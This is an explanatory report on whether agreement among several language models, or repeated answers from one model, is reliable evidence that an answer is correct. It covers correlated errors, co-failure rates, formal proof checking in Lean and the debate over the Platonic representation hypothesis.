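The majority of the panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. When Kohli simulated nine independent models with the same individual error patterns, their majority was right about 94% of the time. On two similar tests the panel did worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other. But a user can't know which model is best without checking answers against the truth. The nine models averaged 67.5% on the main test, so using the whole panel instead of one model picked at random would have gained about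 4.5 points on average.

Agreement among all nine models was evidence that a label was correct, but much weaker evidence than it would have been from independent models. All nine gave the same label to 319 of the sentence pairs, and that label was correct for 290 of them (90.9%). When at least one model gave a different label, the majority label was correct 63.1% of the time. If the models had been equally accurate but made their errors independently, a unanimous label would have been correct more than 99.9% of the time.

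Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies (0.39 on average) than between models from the same company (about 0.44). The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while the correlation between Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout was only 0.16. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

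Kohli estimates that panels of people would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same three tests. This comparison favors the people. The simulated human panels had ten members instead of nine. Kohli formed them by drawing at random from the labels people had given each item, which removes any tendency of two particular people to make the same mistakes. People also determined which answers were correct, so a misconception most of them shared would have counted as correct.

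A more general objection to that standard is that reasonable people can disagree about the right label, so a model that sides with the minority has not clearly made a mistake. For example, people differ over whether it follows that a man playing a guitar on a stage is giving a concert. All nine models were "wrong" on 51 items, and 36 of these came from the third of the test on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the label that the panel preferred, so some of these shared errors are probably defensible readings.

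But ambiguity can't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine models still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, a test with fixed answers in which models pick the better of two replies to a request. The panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%, and the nine models amounted to 1.99 effective votes. So the number of effective votes stays low on clearer questions, while the 90.9% figure for unanimous answers depends more on treating the majority's label as correct.

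### Questions that every model misses

An average correlation between pairs does not show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose models A, B and C answer ten yes/no questions. The table gives two ways their mistakes could be distributed across the questions.

| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | None | None |
| 7 | None | A, B and C |
| 8 | A and B | A |
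| 9 | A and C | B |
| 10 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong, an error rate of 20%, and the two models in each pair are both wrong on exactly one question, or 10%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 4%. The error correlation for each pair is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.375, which is close to Kohli's average. The formula gives 1.71 effective votes in both cases.

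Yet the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, is 0% in the first case and 10% in the second. Unanimous answers are always right in the first case but only six times out of seven in the second. Majority voting does better in the second case, where it is right on 90% of questions. In the first it is right on only 70%, which is worse than any one of the models. Someone who knew only the pairwise correlations couldn't tell the two cases apart.

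Chen (2026) proves this point with a similar example in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and argues that researchers should directly measure the co-failure rate, which is how often all the models are wrong at once. A system that chooses one of the models' answers, by voting or any other method, must fail in those cases, so its accuracy can be no higher than 1 minus the co-failure rate.

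Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem, using 330 mathematics problems that required a written answer. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. Chen compared this rate with two predictions based on correlations between pairs of models. The first assumes that a single hidden difficulty affects all the models and follows a bell curve across problems, which gives a rate of 2.1%. The second allows each of the 2,211 pairs its own correlation, which gives 2.3%. On this evidence, all the models fail together more often than pairwise correlations predict.

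The size of the excess is uncertain because it depends on so few problems. The predictions amount to seven or eight problems and 17 were observed, a gap of about ten. Chen gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1% for the co-failure rate, and estimates that the rate is 2.5 times the simpler prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. If the answer key contains a few errors, the true gap is smaller, because those errors would make every model appear wrong. The calculation is also easy to get wrong. An earlier version of Chen's analysis estimated a 32-fold excess because it used the correlation between right and wrong results, 0.53, instead of the higher correlation between the underlying difficulty scores, 0.78.

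A programming test gives some support. Chen kept only problems whose accepted solution passed the grading program, which guards against faulty answer keys. All 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 problems (7.9%), about three times the simpler prediction, but this result rests on even fewer problems. Chen also left out models built specifically to reason at length before answering, so none of these rates is a limit on what AI can solve.

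Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that every model would otherwise get wrong. Among 130 graduate-level science questions with four options each, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. When 18 models answered 79 of the same questions without seeing the options, there were 10 that none of them got right. Guessing explains much of the difference, since 18 models guessing at random and independently among four options would have only a 0.6% chance of all missing a question. The free-response count is uncertain, though, because five other models graded the answers, and the number of questions that every model missed ranged from 3 to 19 depending on how strict the grading rule was.

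Chen counts a problem as a co-failure even if the models give 67 different wrong answers, though that disagreement would at least warn the user. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test of 15 models, shows that models can have a low co-failure rate and still agree on wrong answers. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the co-failure rate was only 1.6%. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. As in the first case in the table, voting often missed a right answer that at least one model had given.

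### How much does question difficulty explain?

Models can fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. In the earlier example of plant questions, 90% are easy and 10% are hard. Each chatbot gets 12.5% of the easy questions and 87.5% of the hard ones wrong, or 20% overall. If the chatbots' errors are independent within each group, two chatbots are both wrong on 0.9 × 0.125² + 0.1 × 0.875², or 9.1%, of the questions. Their errors have a correlation of 0.32, which comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the two groups.

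*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* tests this explanation on the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then predicts how likely the model is to be right. Any correlation beyond what ability and difficulty explain is excess. Measures that ignored difficulty, including those of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues, showed strong excess correlation. When the analysis included difficulty, the excess shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

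This result is inconclusive because the method has no independent measure of difficulty. It treats a question as hard if many models get it wrong. If every model had learned the same myth, the method would classify the question as hard and show nothing unusual about their agreement. It also estimates a separate difficulty for each answer option, so a wrong answer that every model tends to choose counts as a difficulty too. When the researchers analyzed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have much in common, the excess correlation between them almost disappeared. It returned as they added other companies' models, which correctly answered some of the questions that OpenAI's models tended to get wrong.

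*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* also proves that an analyst who allows enough hidden factors can make any pattern of answers look independent. On the HELM leaderboard, the models may be independent once question difficulty is accounted for, or they may be too alike for the method to detect their dependence. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models form two clusters that match developer and model family more closely than strength in particular subjects, which is evidence of real dependence.

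Other measures of difficulty give different results. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed about each item. Shuffling each model's errors among items with similar levels of disagreement left an average correlation of only 0.06, compared with the actual 0.391. Difficulty measured this way explained 6.8% of how far the panel fell short of the prediction for independent models, or 13.5% with finer categories. But people and models do not always find the same questions hard, as the car-wash question shows, so this approach probably underestimates the role of difficulty. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty did not account for their trend.

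The format of a test can also create shared errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models got right or wrong together more often than overall skill would predict. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. It also depended on a single small model. What remained was barely detectable, and Ali traced it partly to two pairs of nearly identical models.

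Models also share errors on questions without answer options, where a preference for certain letters can't be the cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. The correlation between two models' average errors on each question was 0.60 to 0.69 after adjusting for extreme values and the size of the quantity. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in three models' forecasts of events, where errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

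In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found that the way two models write about unrelated subjects helps predict which mistakes they share, which should not happen if difficulty were the whole explanation. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better a file-compression program compressed two models' replies together than separately, which indicates how much structure the replies share. They then compared this measure with the models' shared wrong answers on ten sets of test questions. To allow for difficulty and tempting options, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match anyway.

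Pairs of models whose replies were less similar in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets, even when the models had similar accuracy and their replies had similar meanings. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, so the difficulty of the questions could still explain many of the shared mistakes. But some pairs do seem to make the same mistakes because of something the models have in common.

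The cause of the correlation doesn't affect how much a person should trust a shared answer. In the plant example, agreement between two chatbots should raise the cat owner's confidence to 88%, not the 94% that independent errors would justify, even though their errors are correlated only because some plants are harder to identify than others. The cause does matter when the owner decides what to do next. If both chatbots learned a mistake from the same page, a model trained on other text might catch it. If the plant is hard to identify from any written description, a third model will probably fail too, and the owner would do better to show the plant to a botanist.

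## On which tasks does agreement among models predict a correct answer?

Agreement among models predicts the correct answer well on mathematics problems and less reliably on science and medical exams. The difference depends partly on how often the models' wrong answers match and partly on how often the models are right.

### Panels of different models

Liu's *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes the best case for trusting agreement. Liu had four models solve each problem without seeing one another's work, and took the most common answer. The models, all from 2025 or early 2026, were Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5.

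In one test, Qwen wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared two ways of choosing among them. Self-consistency picks the answer that Qwen gave most often, while the panel method picks the answer with the most support from the other three models. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, self-consistency got 11 of only 30 problems right (36.7%) and the panel got 17 (56.7%). On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 harder problems, the panel raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6%, a smaller gain but one measured on far more problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 35.9%, which could be chance.

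The panel might have done better only because the other three models were stronger than Qwen. To test this, Liu compared panels of different models with panels made by sampling a single model repeatedly, with the same average accuracy. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference on AIME 2025 and GPQA ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points. The clearest evidence that variety itself helps therefore comes from the same 30 AIME 2024 problems.

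Liu also had the four models answer every problem directly and recorded how often they all agreed.

| Test | Most common answer is right | All four models agree | Answer is right when all four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |
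| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

The two perfect scores cover only 16 problems. But on AIME 2025, the panel's most common answer was wrong on 17 of the 30 problems, and the four models never all gave the same wrong number.

Unanimity was also informative on GPQA, where it multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 5.7, compared with 4.5 on OlympiadBench. Unanimous GPQA answers were less reliable only because the panel's GPQA answers were right much less often overall. On MMLU-Pro, unanimity multiplied the odds by only 2.8, probably because its questions list up to ten options, so models that err have to choose from the same short list.

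### A formula for unanimous errors

Liu's formula for how often a whole panel gives the same wrong answer uses the models' average accuracy (a), their error correlation (ρ), and the probability (s) that a model gives the most common wrong answer when it gets a question wrong.

The formula assumes that questions vary in difficulty, that all the models have the same chance of answering a given question correctly, and that they then succeed or fail independently. This is the earlier example of easy and hard plants with a continuous range of difficulty, and a wider range produces a higher ρ. A model that errs gives the common wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other model gives. For M models:

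P(all give the same wrong answer) = s^M × the product of [(1−a)k + j] / (k + j) for j = 0, 1, …, M−1, where k = 1/ρ − 1

Take four models with an accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.3. Then k is 2.33, (1−a)k is 0.7, and the four fractions are:

0.7/2.33 = 0.30, 1.7/3.33 = 0.51, 2.7/4.33 = 0.62, 3.7/5.33 = 0.69

The first model is wrong 30% of the time. When it is wrong, the second is wrong 51% of the time, because the question is probably hard. When both are wrong, the third is wrong 62% of the time, and so on. Multiplying these rates shows that all four are wrong 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent.

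When all four models are wrong, the probability that they all give the common wrong answer is s⁴. If s is 0.5, this probability is 6.25%, and the panel is unanimously wrong on about 0.4% of questions. If s is 0.9, it is 65.6%, and the panel is unanimously wrong on about 4.3%. All four models are right on 40% of questions in both cases, so a unanimous answer is right 99% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. Accuracy and error correlation are the same in both cases, so measuring only those two can't show how far to trust a unanimous panel.

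The formula's predictions for the seven tests differed from the observed rates of unanimous error by an average of 0.9 percentage points. To get this close, Liu had to allow several common wrong answers per question instead of one. With only one, the formula predicted unanimous errors on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, but the actual rate was 14%. Measuring the inputs also requires questions with known answers, a few hundred by Liu's estimate, so users can't rely on the formula to judge how far to trust a panel on a subject that nobody has tested.

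Liu examined all six GPQA questions on which the panel was unanimously wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in a form the grading program rejected, and a third gave the right quantity per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. The other three look like real shared errors. In one, all four models set up a particle accelerator problem the same way and answered 2,500 revolutions, when the correct answer was 3,536. Only 26 GPQA answers were unanimous, so counting the first three as correct would raise the accuracy of unanimous answers from 77% to 88%.

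### One model agreeing with itself

Asking one model the same question many times is cheaper than asking several models, and many systems use the consistency of its answers as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this measure on 265,000 answers to GPQA and AIME questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, each drawing 50 answers per question.

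When more of the 50 answers matched, the most common one was more likely to be right, but the relationship was weak. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and were generally higher on AIME than on GPQA. The full-sized GPT-4.1 was the most consistent on GPQA, where at least 80% of its answers matched in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so strong agreement was almost no evidence that the answer was right.

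The course participants did not record which version of each model they used. In May 2026, Ding repeated part of the test with recorded versions and 48 GPQA questions. The full-sized model again agreed with itself more than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and both were right 48% of the time. But the problem was less severe in some other models. In a small test with ten answers per question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time when at least 80% of its answers matched.

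Some of this consistency came from the position of the answer options rather than their content. When Ding changed the order of the options, GPT-4.1's preferred answer kept the same content on only 56% of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on only 35%. A model that favors certain positions can give the same letter 50 times regardless of the chemistry.

These results don't contradict Liu's, because repeated answers from one model share everything it learned in training. Repetition can expose an error the model makes only occasionally, but not one it makes every time. Liu found an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples of one model and 0.47 between models from different families. At those correlations, four samples are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes and four different models to about 1.7, by the formula for the effective number of votes.

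In a small comparison between companies, Ding also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected by chance. Sonnet's most common answer was right on 63% of Ding's questions, but Liu's panel, which included Sonnet, scored only 37% on GPQA. Liu's question format or strict grading probably lowered the panel's score, so unanimous answers may be more reliable in science than the 77% in the table suggests.

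In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025, answer medical questions eight times each. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, all eight answers matched on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, an expert-level test where the model did little better than guessing, all eight answers still matched on 29% of questions, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

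If the eight answers differed, the system showed them to the model along with relevant medical documents and asked again, for up to eight rounds. Agreement that took longer to reach was less reliable. By the fourth round, 58.2% of the answers the model settled on were wrong. These questions were harder, but the system's instructions also pushed the model toward agreement by telling it to reduce the spread of its answers. A user who sees only the final vote can't distinguish this kind of agreement from eight matching first answers.

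### The same answer for different reasons

Suppose two doctors diagnose the same heart condition, one from a tracing of the heartbeat and the other from a blood test. Their agreement is stronger evidence than if both had read the tracing, because a faulty tracing could have misled only one of them. Agreement among models might likewise be stronger evidence when they reach the same answer for different reasons. But if a model picks its answer first and makes up a reason afterwards, the different reasons don't show that the models checked the answer separately.

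Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, favor the second interpretation. They asked six models 150 MedQA questions and had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer. Two models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but only 8.8% of the concepts that either model cited appeared on both lists. When the researchers removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again, the answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. They concluded that models often cite reasons that did not determine their answers.

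Both measurements have weaknesses. When the same model answered a question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 13%, so the low overlap between models may reflect loose or inconsistent wording rather than different reasoning. The deletion test can also miss a reason that matters. If a patient has three clear signs of a disease, a good doctor will still make the same diagnosis when any one of them is removed. This may be why deletions changed wrong answers more often than right ones (39.8% versus 21.2%), although models' answers also tend to vary more on questions they get wrong.

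Bolla and colleagues recommend looking for agreement on both the answer and the supporting concepts. That would help expose invented reasons, but matching reasons can also come from a shared error. The four models that answered 2,500 revolutions had all made the same assumption. A rule that required matching reasons would have accepted their answer and rejected that of the two doctors who used different tests.

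Matching reasons are more useful for judging a single model, whose answers nobody expects to be independent and whose reasons may vary widely when it is guessing. Wang and colleagues found that the reasons behind Qwen's unanimous answers supported one another slightly more often when the answers were right. They also gave the model documents containing arguments against its unanimous answers. Depending on the test, it changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. An answer that a model keeps after such a challenge deserves only a little more trust, because Qwen also kept most of its wrong answers.

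Agreement reached for different reasons is therefore stronger evidence if each reason supports the answer and no single cause could make them all wrong. A reader can test the first condition by checking the reasons. In the example of the two doctors, that means looking at the tracing and the blood test, which are better evidence than the doctors' agreement.

### More advisers, more visible disagreement

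Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that adding competent, independent advisers makes the majority more reliable but also makes disagreement more common. They count a panel as split if at least two advisers are on each side of a yes/no question. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a split on 61% of questions.

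If each adviser is right with probability p, then in a large panel each added adviser multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by about p and the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(p(1−p)). These factors are equal when 4(1−p) = p, or p = 0.8. A correct majority is always more likely than a visible split when accuracy is above 80%, but at lower accuracy splits eventually become more likely as the panel grows. This happens at 32 advisers if each is right 75% of the time, at 14 for 70%, and at 6 for 60%.

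A narrow split should lower the user's confidence in the majority's answer, though it doesn't mean that the panel has failed. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time before anyone sees the vote. If the vote is 8 to 6, the probability that the majority is right drops to 84.5%. Opposing votes cancel, so an 8–6 split is exactly as strong evidence as two advisers who agree.

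Unanimity is harder to interpret, because a panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong. If 14 such advisers were independent, they would all be wrong less than once in ten million questions. Correlated errors make this far more common and usually make splits rarer, so a panel of real models can agree more often than an independent one while being less reliable. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent advisers of the same accuracy would split. Fewer splits than expected may be a sign of dependence, but the comparison has to allow for how hard the questions are.

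The results are mathematical, and the researchers did not test how people react to split panels. A product that shows only the majority's answer would hide the margin, which is useful to know, but showing every vote may lead users to distrust a majority that is very likely right.

### Checks that do not depend on agreement

For some tasks, an external check can determine if an answer is correct, whether or not models agree on it. Liu's four models also wrote programs for 164 tasks, and on 147 of them all four programs produced the same outputs on a set of inputs. Running the code on further tests showed that the programs were wrong on 7 of those 147 tasks.

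In another example, from mathematics, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of the same conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart on November 23, 2026. The conjecture, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both have an enormous number of terms. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the determinant has a shortcut, so the work of calculating it grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. The two proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut using only addition and multiplication.

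The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*. They also establish different minimum amounts of work for an n × n grid, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives as exponential in (log n)^(4/3) for Anthropic's proof and in (log n)^(5/4) for OpenAI's. Both minimums grow faster than any fixed power of n.

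The models' agreement on "not equal" would have been poor evidence by itself, because the question has only two possible answers and both models could have learned from published work which one Valiant had proposed. Both proofs passed a check in Lean, a program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, and this settles the question. Lean's result does not depend on how many models accept a step or how similar their training was. If both models had relied on the same false lemma, Lean would have rejected both proofs, whereas a panel of similar models might have accepted them. One proof that passes is enough, so the second adds very little evidence that the theorem is true, though it gives mathematicians another method to study.

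Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the two proofs run to about 73,000 and 440,000 lines of Lean code, and notes that people still have to check that the definitions and assumptions are the intended ones. Agreement can help again here, because if two groups write the formal statement separately and their versions match, a mistake in either is less likely.

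That benefit shrinks if the same model does both jobs. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes this in an earlier pair of results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and models also compared it with the printed version. Novaknown reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covered a weaker theorem than the company had announced. Lean can confirm every step of such a proof without revealing the mismatch, and copies of one model may misread a definition in the same way.

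People can also check a proof by reading it themselves. Lowengrub (2026), in *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof*, worked through the new argument within a week and traced it to a single theorem that links the work needed to calculate certain expressions to a simple property of networks. A reader who can follow the argument from the definitions to the conclusion can see what the theorem says and why it is true, without counting how many models accept it.

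## Do models agree because they are right or because they share a source?

Most chatbot answers come without a proof that a program can check, so how much to trust an answer that models share depends on why they agree. Capable models may become alike because they are all learning about the same world. They may also do so because they learned from the same text, went through similar training, or learned from one another. These explanations can all be true at once, which makes them hard to separate.

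### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) presents the best-known version of the optimistic explanation, which is that models agree because they are right. It argues that the internal representations of neural networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside. In the paper's analogy, text and images are shadows of the real world.

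To compare two models, researchers check whether the same inputs lie close together in both. One researcher described this to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities" (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). Comparing the models' lists of numbers directly is pointless, because the fortieth number in one has no connection to the fortieth in the other.

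Suppose we give a language model the names of five animals and an image model a photograph of each. The table lists each animal's two nearest neighbors in each model.

| Animal | Nearest two in the language model | Nearest two in the image model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Cat, wolf | Wolf, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Cat | Dog, goldfish | Dog, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| Wolf | Dog, shark | Dog, cat | 1 of 2 |
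| Goldfish | Cat, shark | Shark, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Shark | Goldfish, wolf | Goldfish, wolf | 2 of 2 |

The neighbor overlap is the average of the last column, 0.8. Two unrelated models would average 0.5 by chance, because each animal has only four possible neighbors. Chance overlap falls as the number of items grows. Huh and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbors of each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, so chance overlap was about 0.01.

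Researchers gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to image models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that image models represented as similar. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks also had representations more similar to each other's.

According to Quanta Magazine, convergence between models trained on the same data might show only that stronger models better capture that data's quirks. Convergence between models trained on different data is stronger evidence that they have captured something about the world, and convergence between text and image models is stronger still. This is why Huh and colleagues' result attracted so much attention.

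They also give reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favor simple solutions. Their mathematical argument concerns models that learn to distinguish things that occur close together from things paired at random. In the ideal case, such a model gives two things, a and b, a similarity equal (up to a constant) to:

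log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If thunder and lightning each occurred in 1% of moments and were independent, they would occur together in 0.01% of moments. If they actually occur together in 0.5%, that is 50 times as often as they would by chance, so the model places them close together. If every event had exactly one picture and one sentence, this ratio would be the same in pictures and in text for any two events, and a model trained on either would learn the same similarities.

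Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see what picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The highest overlap they found between a language model and an image model was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors out of ten. That is far above chance but far below the maximum of 1, and they leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

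### The 2026 dispute over what converges

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger models get higher similarity scores partly for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Larger models tend to represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and on some measures longer lists score higher even when the numbers are random. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score.

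To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, found the best score again, and repeated this many times. They found the level that 95% of the shuffled scores stayed below, counted only the part of the real score above it, and rescaled the result so that a perfect score was still 1. If the real score is 0.40 and that level is 0.30, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

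Calibration weakened the evidence that models are converging on the same overall arrangement of items. On one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbor overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the arrangement as a whole. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

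Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration may have removed the trend. Some layers score higher by chance than others, and the correction depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance scores, even if the best real match is elsewhere. If those chance scores grow faster than the real score as models get larger, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85, though the family had only three sizes. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

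Their own results also give reason for caution about the trend in neighbor overlap, which both groups accept. In another model family, BLOOMZ, scaling the numbers differently before comparison changed this trend at the middle layer from 0.84 to −0.92. Because the trend there reversed with a processing choice, it is weak support for a claim about reality.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question how much the neighbor test shows. When they increased the collection from 1,024 captioned pictures to 15 million, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Pairs of models trained on the same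 kind of data still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62.

Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between image and language models fell as the collection grew when they counted each item's ten nearest neighbors, but stayed steady when they counted the nearest 1%. They conclude that such models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Shi and colleagues add that counting only ten neighbors is a stricter test in a larger collection, which at least partly explains the fall.

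*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates which items a model treats as related from how far apart it places them. It reports that models converge on the relations but much less on the distances. The convergence in relations also appears in a network that connects every item by the shortest possible links, which You, Jang and colleagues take as evidence that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links the models shared in such networks were between nearest neighbors, so comparing the networks mostly repeats the neighbor test.

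The groups therefore disagree more about how to measure the trend than about whether text and image models group things in roughly the same way. Language models resemble each other far more closely than they resemble image models. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models descriptions of pictures from the same category, and the models' similarity rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across families. But all six learned from text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that they represent the world accurately than a comparable match between text and image models would be.

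### Why similar representations do not establish true answers

Two models may represent Canberra and Sydney as similar, since both are Australian cities, and still wrongly name Sydney as the capital. Tempting wrong answers are often similar to the right one, so agreement about which answers are similar doesn't show that the models can tell which is correct.

Convergence can also make a shared error more stable. The similarity formula depends on how often things occur together in the data, not on whether the data are accurate. If most writers describe Napoleon as unusually short, a model that learns the text perfectly will associate Napoleon with shortness, and more text from similar writers will strengthen the association. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they say they expect larger models to amplify the biases in their data less but reflect them more accurately.

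Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that models' representations were more alike for common words than for rare ones. The results suggest that the noise in a representation shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the noise. Sampling error shrinks with sample size in the same way. They propose that models converge on a record of which objects have which attributes, such as which animals have fur. Their result is consistent with that proposal, but also with models converging on what people usually write about those objects.

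Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to make a more general objection. Suppose something inside a model becomes active when the model processes a picture of a dog or a picture of a horse in poor light. It might represent dogs, in which case the horse is a mistake, or it might represent "dogs or badly lit horses", and then there is no mistake. Correlations between pictures and activity can't show which it represents. Two models that both confuse the horse with a dog would look perfectly aligned. Landau and Keren suggest studying what a model uses a representation for, because success or failure at a task gives a standard for what counts as an error.

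*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a different objection, that the "statistical model of reality" is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it. This is mainly an objection to the name "Platonic". Models could still converge on representations that encode the same statistics, and it would still matter whether those statistics came from the world or from what people write.

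### Common causes of agreement

Two models with a known common origin can make almost identical mistakes. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision is a version of the text-only Llama 3.1 70B with image processing added. Kim and colleagues found that the two chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both missed, compared with an average of 60% for all pairs of models on the same leaderboard. But these two models share much more than pretraining text, so their agreement doesn't show the effect of overlapping text by itself.

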